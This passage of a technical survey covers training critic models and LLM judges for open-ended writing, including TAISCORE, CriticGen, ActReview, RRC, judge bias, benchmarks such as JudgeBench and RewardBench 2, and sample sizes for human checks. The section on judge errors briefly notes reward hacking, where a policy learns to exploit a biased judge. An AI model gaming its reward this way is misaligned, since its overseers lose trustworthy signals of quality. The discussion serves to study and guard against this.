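The raters liked critiques from some of the three alternative critics much more than critiques from others, but the resulting revisions were about equally good. The raters also agreed with each other more often about revisions (74–80% of the time) than about critiques (59–63%), which is a practical reason to judge the revision.

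*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, from August 2026, tests this in a controlled comparison on 1,000 writing tasks from WritingBench. In one half, the same policy revised the same answer twice, once with advice from a smaller critic and once with advice from a larger one. In the other half, a smaller and a larger model each revised the same answer using the same critique. A judge rated each critique without seeing the revision, and separately rated how closely the revision followed it. WritingBench's grader measured the improvement. The table shows the changes on 10-point scales across several pairs of models.

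| What became larger | Quality of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| The revising model | unchanged | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

In one example, an 8B critic advised adding a rival to a martial-arts story and strengthening the mentor's role, and the policy made most of the changes. A 32B critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending, but the policy adopted only isolated parts of the advice. The 32B critic's critique scored higher than the 8B critic's (9.00 against 8.33), but the policy's score for following it was lower (3.50 against 8.75).

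The example shows how good advice can be too difficult for the policy, but the averages are weaker evidence of this. The judge rated the larger critics' advice only slightly better, so large gains were unlikely, and the gains were positive in all five comparisons. A larger model might also improve a smaller model's answer without any critique. The experiment didn't test this, so some of the larger revisers' advantage may come from ordinary writing ability.

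### TAISCORE: scoring the critique and revision together

The same paper proposes a reward called TAISCORE, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- Critique quality measures whether the critique identifies an important weakness that exists, and gives specific advice that the policy can act on.
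- Uptake measures whether the revision follows the advice.
- Targeted gain measures whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed.
- Faithfulness measures whether the critique and the revision still fit the original instruction.

The judge writes the four diagnostics as reasoning, then gives a final score from 1 to 10. This score alone is the reward, and it isn't a fixed average of the diagnostics.

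Suppose the critique is that a story's ending is weak, and the policy improves the dialogue but leaves the ending unchanged. A reward based only on the result would credit the critique for the improvement. Under TAISCORE's instructions, the judge should give a low score when the answer improves for reasons unrelated to the critique, and should also penalise revisions that have become too long.

### Training the critic and the policy in turns

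The critic and the policy both start as Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, the critic trains first while the policy stays fixed. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, the policy revises the answer once from each critique, and GRPO compares the four TAISCOREs.

The researchers then train the policy while keeping the critic fixed. The policy answers 3,000 new prompts and revises each answer using the critic's feedback. A judge that isn't shown the critiques compares each revision with the first answer, and the researchers draw 2,000 pairs at random from those where the judge preferred the revision. They then train the policy on these pairs with DPO, so that it learns to write answers like its revisions without needing the critic.

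The next round trains the critic on the improved policy, which has different weaknesses and may be able to follow harder advice. After three rounds, the policy's WritingBench score had risen from 72.33 to 76.72.

The researchers compared TAISCORE with simpler rewards. For the critique-only reward, a judge scored the critique without seeing the revision. For the outcome-only reward, the judge compared the revision with the first answer without seeing the critique. The table shows WritingBench scores, first for answers that the original policy revised once and then for policies after DPO training. The last column gives the percentage of reference points that each trained policy's research reports covered on DeepResearch-Gym.

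| Source of advice | After one revision | Trained policy | Trained policy, research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision or training | 72.33 | 72.33 | 71.9% |
| Revision without a critique | 73.30 | – | – |
| Untrained 120B critic | 73.82 | 75.41 | 73.5% |
| 8B critic, critique-only reward | 74.23 | 75.18 | 74.2% |
| 8B critic, outcome-only reward | 74.44 | 75.63 | 74.4% |
| 8B critic, TAISCORE | 75.11 | 75.96 | 75.2% |
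| TAISCORE, trained in turns | – | 76.72 | 76.1% |

### How much does TAISCORE add?

The clearest evidence that TAISCORE critiques help comes from a test that swapped them between answers. A single revision added 2.78 points when the critique was written for that answer, 0.55 when it was written for a different answer, and 0.97 when there was no critique. The benefit therefore depended on the critique matching the answer, and about two-thirds of the 2.78-point gain was beyond what revision achieved without a critique.

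The full improvement from 72.33 to 76.72 is harder to attribute. Training the policy on revisions prompted by the untrained 120B critic produced 70% of it. The paper doesn't report results for a policy trained on revisions made without a critique, which could show how much of the gain came from choosing better rewrites. It also doesn't test the untrained 8B model as a critic, so the benefit of training the critic is uncertain.

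TAISCORE led the outcome-only reward by 0.67 points after one revision and by 0.33 points for the trained policies. The paper argues that an outcome-only reward does worse because it also rewards improvements the critique didn't cause. But GRPO largely cancels out the reward for those improvements, as it does for lucky revisions of code and maths.

A simpler explanation is that the outcome-only reward had three possible values, compared with TAISCORE's ten, and used one revision per critique. If the judge preferred 80% of revisions, all four critiques would receive the same reward of 1 in 41% of groups, and the critic would learn nothing from those groups. RCO's average of ten verdicts would have been a stronger outcome-only reward, although it needs five times as many revisions.

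Confirming the small differences between trained policies also requires repeated training runs. The researchers generated three sets of answers from each trained policy, and the standard deviations on WritingBench were around 0.1. These deviations measure variation in the answers, but not how much the policy would change if training were repeated.

Matching the critic to the policy seems to matter more. The Qwen3-8B policy reached 75.96 with the critic trained with it, 75.08 with a critic trained with Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. Both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained 120B critic, so an old critic may not be worth using after a team changes its policy.

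### CriticGen: scoring, explaining, suggesting and rewriting

CriticGen, from September 2026, uses two models. The first writes criteria for a particular question and answer, such as whether the conclusion follows from the steps. The second judges, critiques and revises the answer, one criterion at a time. Both learn by imitation, so training requires no reinforcement learning or human critiques.

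GPT-5 wrote the examples, including their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same answers, and Du and colleagues kept only the examples on which all three scores agreed. This left about 1.2 million examples for the second model. The filter compares only the scores, so it can keep an example that has a correct score but a poor suggestion or rewrite.

Writing the reason and suggestion first seems to improve the rewrite. GPT-5 judged 73.5% of a 4B model's rewritten answers to be improvements. The share fell to 60.5% when training left out the reasons, 61.6% when it left out the suggestions, and 62.4% when the model learned only to rewrite.

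CriticGen's training produced a modest gain. It raised the 7B model's improvement rate from 69.5% to 73.2%, slightly below the 73.8% of Ministral 3, a 14B model without this training. It also reduced the share of answers that became worse from 10.8% to 6.7%, but a 32B model without this training made only 4.3% worse.

GPT-5 graded each rewrite only on the criterion that prompted it, so a rewrite that was clearer but lost a fact could count as an improvement under a clarity criterion. The first model writes about eight criteria per answer, so a team would also have to choose among the resulting rewrites or combine them.

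The evidence for CriticGen is also less relevant to open-ended writing than its design suggests. The questions came from five reasoning datasets, mostly maths, and Du and colleagues list long-form writing among the areas that need further tests. People rated the relevance of its criteria at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for a fixed checklist, but they didn't rate its suggestions or rewrites.

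### Reusing feedback that people gave for other reasons

Some open-ended work already comes with written criticism and a response to it. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic of research papers on reviews from machine-learning conferences and the authors' replies. Reviewers often say what is wrong without saying how to fix it, but the reply may describe a fix, such as a new experiment or a clearer explanation. GPT-5.4 reads the review and the reply, then writes the comment a more helpful reviewer could have made, with a diagnosis and specific suggestions.

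The critic, an 8B model, first imitates these comments. For reinforcement learning, GPT-5.4 writes a rubric for each example, based partly on a human-written reference and on weaknesses in the critic's attempts. GRPO then compares eight comments. A comment that breaks one of the rubric's strict requirements receives no reward, and the others receive a weighted score. Nobody revises the paper during training to test the advice, so the reward measures only whether it looks useful.

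In human evaluation, the critic's suggestions were more useful for revision, but its technical accuracy was still inadequate. The researchers checked 500 of the GPT-5.4 training comments by hand and found 84.8% acceptable. The critic may have learned some bad advice from the other 15%. Also, an author's reply describes only one possible way to fix a paper.

The table compares the human work behind the five methods.

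| Method | Replacement for an answer key | Human work used in training | What people evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | a model that applies 16 principles | principles, helpfulness labels, many of the prompts | 18,409 comparisons of models' answers |
| RCO | a judge that compares answers | prompts from public datasets, instructions for the judge | critiques and revisions for 200 answers |
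| TAISCORE | a judge that scores the critique and revision | prompts from public datasets, a four-part scoring guide | policies' answers to 50 prompts |
| CriticGen | examples written by GPT-5 | public questions, three broad types of criteria | criteria for 240 answers |
| ActReview | rubrics written by GPT-5.4 | reviews of 15,819 papers and the authors' replies | training comments and the critic's advice |

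The judges are another source of human influence, because developers usually train general-purpose models partly on human preferences. A team that collects no preferences of its own still relies on the ones used to train its judges.

### When the judge is wrong

A critic trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

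$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is bias and $\epsilon$ is random error. A critic can tolerate a lot of random error. If a judge reverses each preference with probability $e$, a critique's expected utility changes from $u$ to $e + (1-2e)u$. With an error rate of 30%, utilities of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.62 and 0.46. The better critique still gets the higher reward on average, and RCO's repeated verdicts help to reveal the smaller difference.

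RCO's tests with different judges fit this calculation. The Llama-3-8B critic reached an average utility of 84.7 with GPT-4o as its training judge. It reached 82.6 when the original 8B model judged the revisions, although that model was right only 69.7% of the time on RewardBench. With a judge that was right 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance, the critic reached 77.5, not much above the untrained critic's 75.8. A moderately accurate judge may therefore be enough if its errors are random.

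Bias is harder to remove. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists preferences for an answer's position, for style over substance and for the judge's own writing. Showing answers in both orders reduces the first of these. If a judge favours long answers, however, critiques that ask for more detail will keep earning higher rewards, and averaging more verdicts won't help. (A policy can also learn to exploit the judge directly.)

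RCO's human evaluation suggests that such biases may have affected the comparison with critique preferences. GPT-4 favoured RCO by 87.0 to 68.7 on dialogue and by 86.0 to 79.0 on summaries, but across these two tasks human raters preferred RCO's revisions in 26 cases and the alternative's in 25. On maths and code they preferred RCO's by 50 to 14. The human test used different prompts and only one policy, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was wrong. Still, RCO's advantage over critique preferences is clear only where answers can be checked. Human raters did prefer RCO to the untrained critic on dialogue and summaries, by 45 cases to 19.

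The evidence for TAISCORE on writing is stronger. Three students compared answers without knowing which policy had written them, and the researchers took the majority vote. The policy trained with the TAISCORE critic beat the original policy on 42 of 50 prompts and lost on 3. It beat the policy trained with the untrained 120B critic by 35 to 7, and training in turns beat training once by 36 to 5. The students noticed improvements that had looked small in the WritingBench scores. But they didn't rate research reports or compare TAISCORE with the outcome-only reward, so the evidence for its more elaborate scoring still comes from automatic graders.

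The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions from 200 prompts, four per prompt. Its top choice matched that of gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of prompts. This overstates their agreement, because either judge could have several tied top choices, and one in common counted as a match. If each judge picked two of the four at random, they would share at least one 83% of the time. Comparing revisions in pairs gives a better measure. When neither judge scored the two revisions equally, they agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The critiques in this test came from the untrained critic, so the test can't show whether the judges would still agree after the critic had learned what gpt-oss-120B rewards.

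Even when agreement is high, judges can share a bias. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges to train policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could previously name, including ones that never appeared in training. Judges from four laboratories showed a similar bias. When a majority vote of five judges replaced the single judge, the two policies still stopped naming 85% and 95% of the capitals they could previously name. Judges' mistakes about individual answers, by contrast, hardly affected the policies' answers to new questions.

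These experiments trained policies rather than critics, but a critic might generalise from a judge's biases in the same way. If a judge scores unrhymed poems slightly lower, a critic trained with it could learn to tell every poet to rhyme. A second judge with the same bias wouldn't reveal the problem, and a test on 50 writing prompts might include only one or two requests for poems.

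## Testing a judge and a critic before relying on them

A biased judge passes its bias on to the models it is used to train, and a critic with accurate verdicts may still give useless advice. A team can detect many of these problems with a few hundred labelled examples before it starts a training run.

### Agreement with people

The team begins with pairs of answers to its own prompts and keeps these pairs out of the judge's training data. At least two people choose the better answer in each pair, because how often they agree indicates how well a judge could do. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a set of image and text tasks with strong expert consensus, the best judges were right 66–75% of the time, while people were right more than 90% of the time.

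Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges and warn that plain agreement overstates a judge's ability because it includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose people prefer a new policy's answer to the old policy's in 80% of pairs, and the judge prefers it in 90%. Even if the judge's choices were unrelated to people's, the two would agree on $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of pairs, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.23.

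A team can test a judge that scores single answers by comparing its scores with people's. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, had three legal experts grade answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law, then chose the judge whose scores correlated best with the experts'. A judge that gives every answer two points too many can still have a perfect correlation. The extra points don't matter in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but they can let weaker answers through when a team keeps only answers above a fixed score.

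### Swapping the answers

A pairwise judge should see every pair in both orders. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) averages the two results, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets 50%. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, which gives the same judge 0% and one that picks at random each time 25%.

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a basic prompt, which Tan and colleagues call no better than random guessing, although it is twice what coin flips would score under the benchmark's rule. The rule also favours scalar reward models, whose scores don't depend on the order of the responses. A team learns more by reporting how many pairs its judge gets right in both orders, how many it gets wrong in both, and how often its verdict changes with the order.

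Other irrelevant changes can alter a verdict. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) reports that all 26 judges it tested on code were sensitive to factors such as answer order, variable names and misleading comments. A team can test for this by renaming the variables in one answer and having the judge compare the pair again.

### Controlling for length and style

People often prefer the longer answer, so a judge can score well by favoring length. The simplest check is to measure its accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. If people preferred the longer answer in 65% of pairs, a judge that is right on 85% of those but only 55% of the rest would still score 74.5% overall.

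Rewriting answers gives a more direct test. RM-Bench has right and wrong answers to each question in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. Every right answer is compared with every wrong one, so its 529 maths questions produce 4,761 comparisons (*RM-OPD*, 2026). *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that RewardBench rarely exposes judges that miss subtle errors or favour polish, the two weaknesses RM-Bench targets. A team can run a similar test on its own pairs by having a model add headings and extra words to the worse answer, but someone has to check that the rewrite didn't also improve the content.

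### Hard pairs from the policy's own answers

JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Tan and colleagues took difficult questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can learn little from their style about which is right. The researchers also removed answers that a program had marked wrong only because of their format.

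The method works with any policy and any questions that have answer keys, so a team can build pairs from its own policy's answers. These pairs are closer than public ones to what the judge will grade in training. This matters most if the same model will be both policy and judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs but on only 44.8% of pairs built from its own answers.

Models were usually about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge and 64.6% as a solver. But the two scores differed more in some subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding questions but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the maths questions and judged 75.0% of the maths pairs correctly. A policy that writes good code may therefore still be poor at judging it.

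### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with 20 common benchmarks. Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the best score in each category among the leading models in the researchers' tests.

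| Category | Prompts | What the judge has to detect | Source of the labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | made-up or wrong facts | two language models that had to agree | 87.2% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | a broken rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | programs | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | wrong solutions | majority vote, then a check by hand | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | wrongly answering or refusing a request | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a check by hand | 96.9% |
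| Focus | 495 | answers that miss the question | wrong answers made by altering the prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | any right answer among several | a check by hand | 90.6% |

The Ties category has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. A judge that scored "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0 would pass.

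The overall score is the plain average of the six category scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. A team that cares mainly about how well a model follows exact instructions should look at the score for that category, where the model with the highest overall score got 66.3% and most others got below 55%.

Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven benchmarks. The results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, but the scores were much worse at predicting how well reinforcement learning worked.

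### Where the scores stand

In early 2025, o3-mini had the best JudgeBench score in Tan and colleagues' tests, at 80.9%. Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a page that collects published results, lists DeepSeek-V3 at 84.2% in January 2026. The site's broader *reward modeling* page lists a method called OpenRS at 93.3%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page still classes the test as unsaturated. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, led Malik and colleagues' tests with 84.1%. The highest RewardBench 2 score on Wizwand is 92.1%.

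Such lists are a poor basis for choosing a judge, because papers run different versions of the tests. *RM-OPD* used only 163 of the JudgeBench pairs and 633 of the RewardBench 2 prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out Ties and set aside another 500 prompts for developing its method. The same model's score can also differ a lot between papers. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and the scalar model INF-ORM 76.5% in Malik and colleagues' tests, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* put INF-ORM ahead, with 80.7% to Gemini's 71.2%. A team should test its candidates itself, using the same prompts and scoring rules for each.

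A judge with a high general score may also do poorly in a specialised field. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of research ideas, one from an accepted conference paper and one from a rejected paper. Skywork-Reward-V2 was right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the best existing judge reached 62.8%. On 50 pairs with one idea from a human and one from a language model, Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with experts only 21% of the time. A result so far below chance suggests a consistent bias, perhaps towards the way language models write.

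### Does learning to judge make a model better at answering?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained Qwen-2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, to choose between two answers to a question about an image. Despite its name, LLaVA-Critic-R1 is a judge. They trained it with GRPO on 40,000 preference labels from people and GPT models. The right choice earned 90% of the reward, and following the required format, with reasoning before the verdict, earned the other 10%.

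The model also became better at answering questions. Its average score on the 22 answering tests rose from 53.4 to 56.4, or 3.0 points. The paper reports an average gain of 5.7%, but that figure is relative and includes two tests of judging. Writing out reasoning may itself help, so the researchers also trained a version that was rewarded only for the format. It averaged 54.0, so most of the gain came from learning to judge.

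| Training | Answering, 22 tests | Judging, 2 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| 40,000 judging examples | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| 70,000 answering examples | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Both, mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Judging, then answering | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Answering, then judging | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training the model to judge improved its answers almost as much as training it to answer did, but training it to answer made it a worse judge. A team that uses one model for both should therefore test its judging again after every round of policy training.

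Wang and colleagues also had the model answer each question 128 times and pick its own best answer through a knockout of pairwise comparisons. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 64.0%, compared with 58.3% for majority voting. At least one of the 128 answers was right on 93.9% of questions, but this overstates how much better a judge could do, because 128 tries at a multiple-choice question will usually include a lucky guess. Still, choosing among many answers from the real policy is a useful last test for a judge, and pairwise benchmarks don't show how often a judge fails at it.

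### Fixes, regressions and a control

A team should test a critic on answers from the policy it will advise. The team should measure verdict accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, so a critic can't appear accurate by rejecting everything. It should also count fixes (wrong answers made right) separately from regressions (right answers made wrong). A net gain of 2 points could come from 3 fixes and 1 regression per 100 answers, or from 20 fixes and 18 regressions. The second critic would harm a stronger policy, which has fewer wrong answers to fix.

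The policy might also have improved its answer without advice. To find out, the team has it revise the same answers after a fixed instruction such as "Improve the answer", and also has it solve each problem again from scratch. Suppose that $b$ of $n$ problems come out right only with the critique and $c$ only without it. The gain and its 95% margin of error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

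With 300 problems, $b = 30$ and $c = 15$, the critique adds 5 points, give or take 4.3. A gain of 2 or 3 points on a test of this size could easily be chance.

### Scoring a critique by the correction

Many benchmarks for critics check only the verdict. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques from one such benchmark, CriticBench. About a third of the critiques with right verdicts were of low quality (26.0% of all critiques). Of the critiques with wrong verdicts, 78% were good, compared with 68% of those with right verdicts. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 123 critiques, only 23 of which had wrong verdicts, so this difference may be due to chance.

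RealCritic instead scores the corrected answer that the model being tested writes after its critique. It has 2,093 questions from five maths datasets and three multiple-choice ones, each with an answer from another model. About half of these answers are right. The researchers preferred wrong answers from strong models, because their detailed reasoning gives a critic more to examine, and right answers from weak models, because these often contain muddled steps and are harder to assess. In a separate test, the model criticises and corrects its own answer.

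| Model | Solving from scratch | Correcting its own answer | Correcting another model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Tang and colleagues compare the last column with the 50% of supplied answers that were already right, and by that standard every model helped. But four of the six would have scored higher by solving the problems without the supplied answers. Only o1-mini gained from correcting its own answers, and that gain is doubtful because the grading program may have failed to read some of its first answers. On one maths dataset, its first answers scored 20.1%, while every other model scored at least 40%, and its corrected answers scored 44.1%.

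The averages also hide large losses in accuracy. On GPQA's science questions, Qwen2.5-72B lowered accuracy from 50% to 26.8%, so it must have replaced at least 46% of the right answers with wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers.

In RealCritic, the same model writes the critique and the correction, so a good score may come from skill at the task rather than at critiquing. The researchers adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage models from just solving the problem again. A team whose critic will advise a different policy still has to test the two together.

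### Do the rankings match?

Three models were tested on both JudgeBench and RealCritic. On JudgeBench, where models judge pairs of answers, o1-mini scored 65.7%, GPT-4o 56.6% and Llama-3.1-70B 52.3%. On RealCritic, where they correct other models' answers, Llama scored 0.7 points higher than GPT-4o, but that difference is too small to be meaningful. o1-mini came first on both tests, but three models are too few to draw further conclusions.

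*CriticEval* (2024) offers some evidence that scoring critiques directly can work. When two models revised answers using critiques from three sources, higher-scoring critiques led to better revisions. The size of the improvement was much harder to predict from the scores. On tasks with checkable answers, language-model critiques scoring 2.24 and 7.53 led InternLM2-20B to corrected-answer scores of 7.15 and 10.33, while human critiques scoring 8.00 led to 50.50. The half-point difference between the two highest critique scores corresponded to about a fivefold difference in results.

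CTRL's first training stage improved the critic's verdicts but not the revisions, which suggests the same caution. A judging test is an easy way to rule out bad critics, but the choice among the rest should depend on the corrections they lead to.

### How many critiques people should check

These tests miss critiques that are wrong in ways no answer key covers, so people have to read some. The sample size depends on the expected flaw rate $p$ and the acceptable margin of error $e$:

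$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

To estimate a flaw rate near 25% to within 5 points at 95% confidence, a team needs about 288 critiques ($3.84 \times 0.1875 / 0.0025$). Halving the margin requires four times as many critiques.

| Margin of error | Flaw rate near 10% | Flaw rate near 25% | Flaw rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 138 | 288 | 384 |
| 3 points | 384 | 800 | 1,067 |
| 2 points | 864 | 1,801 | 2,401 |

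Published checks are often smaller. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* validated its reward on 49 critiques and found 86% accuracy, with a margin of about 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. It used the same critiques to compare seven grading methods with three models each. Choosing the best method on the same examples used to measure its accuracy tends to exaggerate that accuracy, and another method with the chosen model graded only two fewer critiques correctly. Xin and colleagues checked 200 items and found 84.5% agreement, with a margin of 5 points.

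Comparing two critics requires a larger sample than measuring one. With 288 critiques from each, the margin of error on the difference in flaw rates is almost 7 percentage points, so the team couldn't reliably tell a 20% flaw rate from a 25% one. They would need about 1,090 critiques per critic to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

These formulas assume independent examples, so a team should take one critique per prompt. They also assume that the checkers are right. If 25% of critiques are flawed, and checkers miss 30% of the flawed ones and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones, they will report a rate of about 21%, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

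### Who should check them

Ordinary annotators can judge whether a critique is clear and whether a revision followed it, but not reliably whether a legal argument or a proof is sound. Tan and colleagues warn that on difficult questions, crowdworkers may favour an answer because it is longer or seems plausible. Judging such answers requires at least two people who could have done the task themselves. For their expert-labelled pairs, Xin and colleagues had two experts choose independently and then discuss their disagreements.

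Expert time is the main resource these tests require. CriticGPT's contractors took about 50 minutes to write a critique, and at that pace 288 checks would take 240 hours. An answer key or a planted error makes each check faster. But experts also need to examine some answers without seeing the critique, because otherwise the team can't count the faults the critic missed.

### Sampling from current answers

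A judge can pass every test and then become less accurate, because training changes the answers it grades. A frozen MetaRM similarly lost accuracy as the judge's critiques changed. The human check should therefore use the latest policy's answers to a random sample of training prompts.

A purely random sample contains few of the highest-scoring answers, which training reinforces most. The team can check extra answers from that group and then weight each group's result by its share of all answers. Suppose it checks 150 judgments of the top-scoring 10% of answers and 150 of the rest, and finds flaws in 40% and 20% of them, respectively. The overall rate is $0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 22\%$, whereas pooling the 300 judgments would give 30%. The 40% rate is also a concern on its own, because the judge is less reliable on the answers it rewards most.

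Repeating a full check on every saved version of the policy would take too much work. A smaller check of about 72 critiques is enough to estimate a rate near 25% to within 10 points, which would reveal a large change. The team can do a full check when the smaller check's results look worse, and before releasing a model.

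## Using a judge's score as the reward

A judge outputs text, but a training algorithm needs a simpler signal. DPO only requires a label for the better of two answers, so a pairwise verdict is enough. GRPO requires a number for every answer in a group, and training with the same judge can produce quite different policies depending on how the team computes that number.

### Scores, probabilities and wins

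A single-answer judge ends its text with a score, which a program can use directly. The main problem is ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example in which six of eight answers to a prompt score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied, so GRPO can teach the policy to avoid the worst answer but can't teach it which of the top six is best.

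*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that sparse rewards in a retrieval task left only about 6.5% of GRPO groups with a useful training signal. A more finely graded reward solved that problem by breaking ties within groups. But retrieval improved consistently only after the researchers added a rubric based on expert knowledge, so breaking ties helps only if the extra distinctions reflect quality.

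A pairwise judge can compare each answer with a reference answer, and the probability of its verdict can serve as the reward. Mahan and colleagues used the log-odds of this probability. The method works less well when the judge writes its reasons first, because the verdict is usually settled by the end of the text and its probability is close to 0 or 1. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single-answer judge on HelpSteer3 and found that 88% of its verdict probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

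An answer can therefore get 0.98 whether it is barely better than the reference or far better. GRPO can also magnify meaningless differences. If four answers get 0.98 and four get 0.99, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1.

A third option is to have the judge compare the answers in a group and count each answer's wins. The table shows the GRPO advantages that the three methods would give five of the eight answers in one group. The scores come from the example above, and the probabilities and wins are made up.

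| Answer | Score | Advantage | Verdict probability | Advantage | Wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.8 | +0.47 | 0.98 | +0.77 | 7 | +1.53 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | +0.47 | 0.98 | +0.77 | 3 | −0.22 |
| Sixth | 0.8 | +0.47 | 0.02 | −1.29 | 2 | −0.65 |
| Seventh | 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.02 | −1.29 | 1 | −1.09 |
| Worst | 0 | −2.56 | 0.02 | −1.29 | 0 | −1.53 |

Only the win count separates the best answer from the fifth, but it doesn't show how much worse the last answer is than the seventh. The scores show that clearly.

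### RRC: rewards from rankings

Wang and colleagues argue that generative judges are better at ranking answers than at scoring them, so their method, RRC, uses only the judge's verdicts on which answer is better. In one version, the judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and an answer earns a reward of 0.1 for each comparison it wins. A group of eight answers takes 28 comparisons.

The verdicts can contradict one another. With eight votes per pair, a judge might prefer A to B by 7–1, B to C by 6–2 and C to A by 5–3, which gives each answer one win. RRC accepts the most one-sided results first and drops any that would complete a cycle. Here it drops the 5–3 result, so A gets two wins, B one and C none. Without this step, scores on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, were 0.6 points lower with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter one.

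The other version compares each answer with a set of anchors, which are answers that a fixed reference policy generated before training. The reward is 0.1 for each anchor the answer beats.

Wang and colleagues want the gap between two rewards to reflect the difference in quality. The first version doesn't really achieve this, because eight consistently ranked answers always get 7, 6, 5 wins and so on, whether the best answer is slightly or vastly better than the others. Anchors preserve more information, because two similar answers beat roughly the same anchors. But if the policy improves until its answers all beat every anchor, they all get the same reward, and the team needs new anchors.

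The judges learned from 40,500 human preferences in HelpSteer3 and the annotators' written reasons for them, while the scalar model learned from the preferences alone. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with reward models of the same size. All four benchmarks use a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
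|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability, after reasons | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Verdict probability, no reasons | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 | – |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
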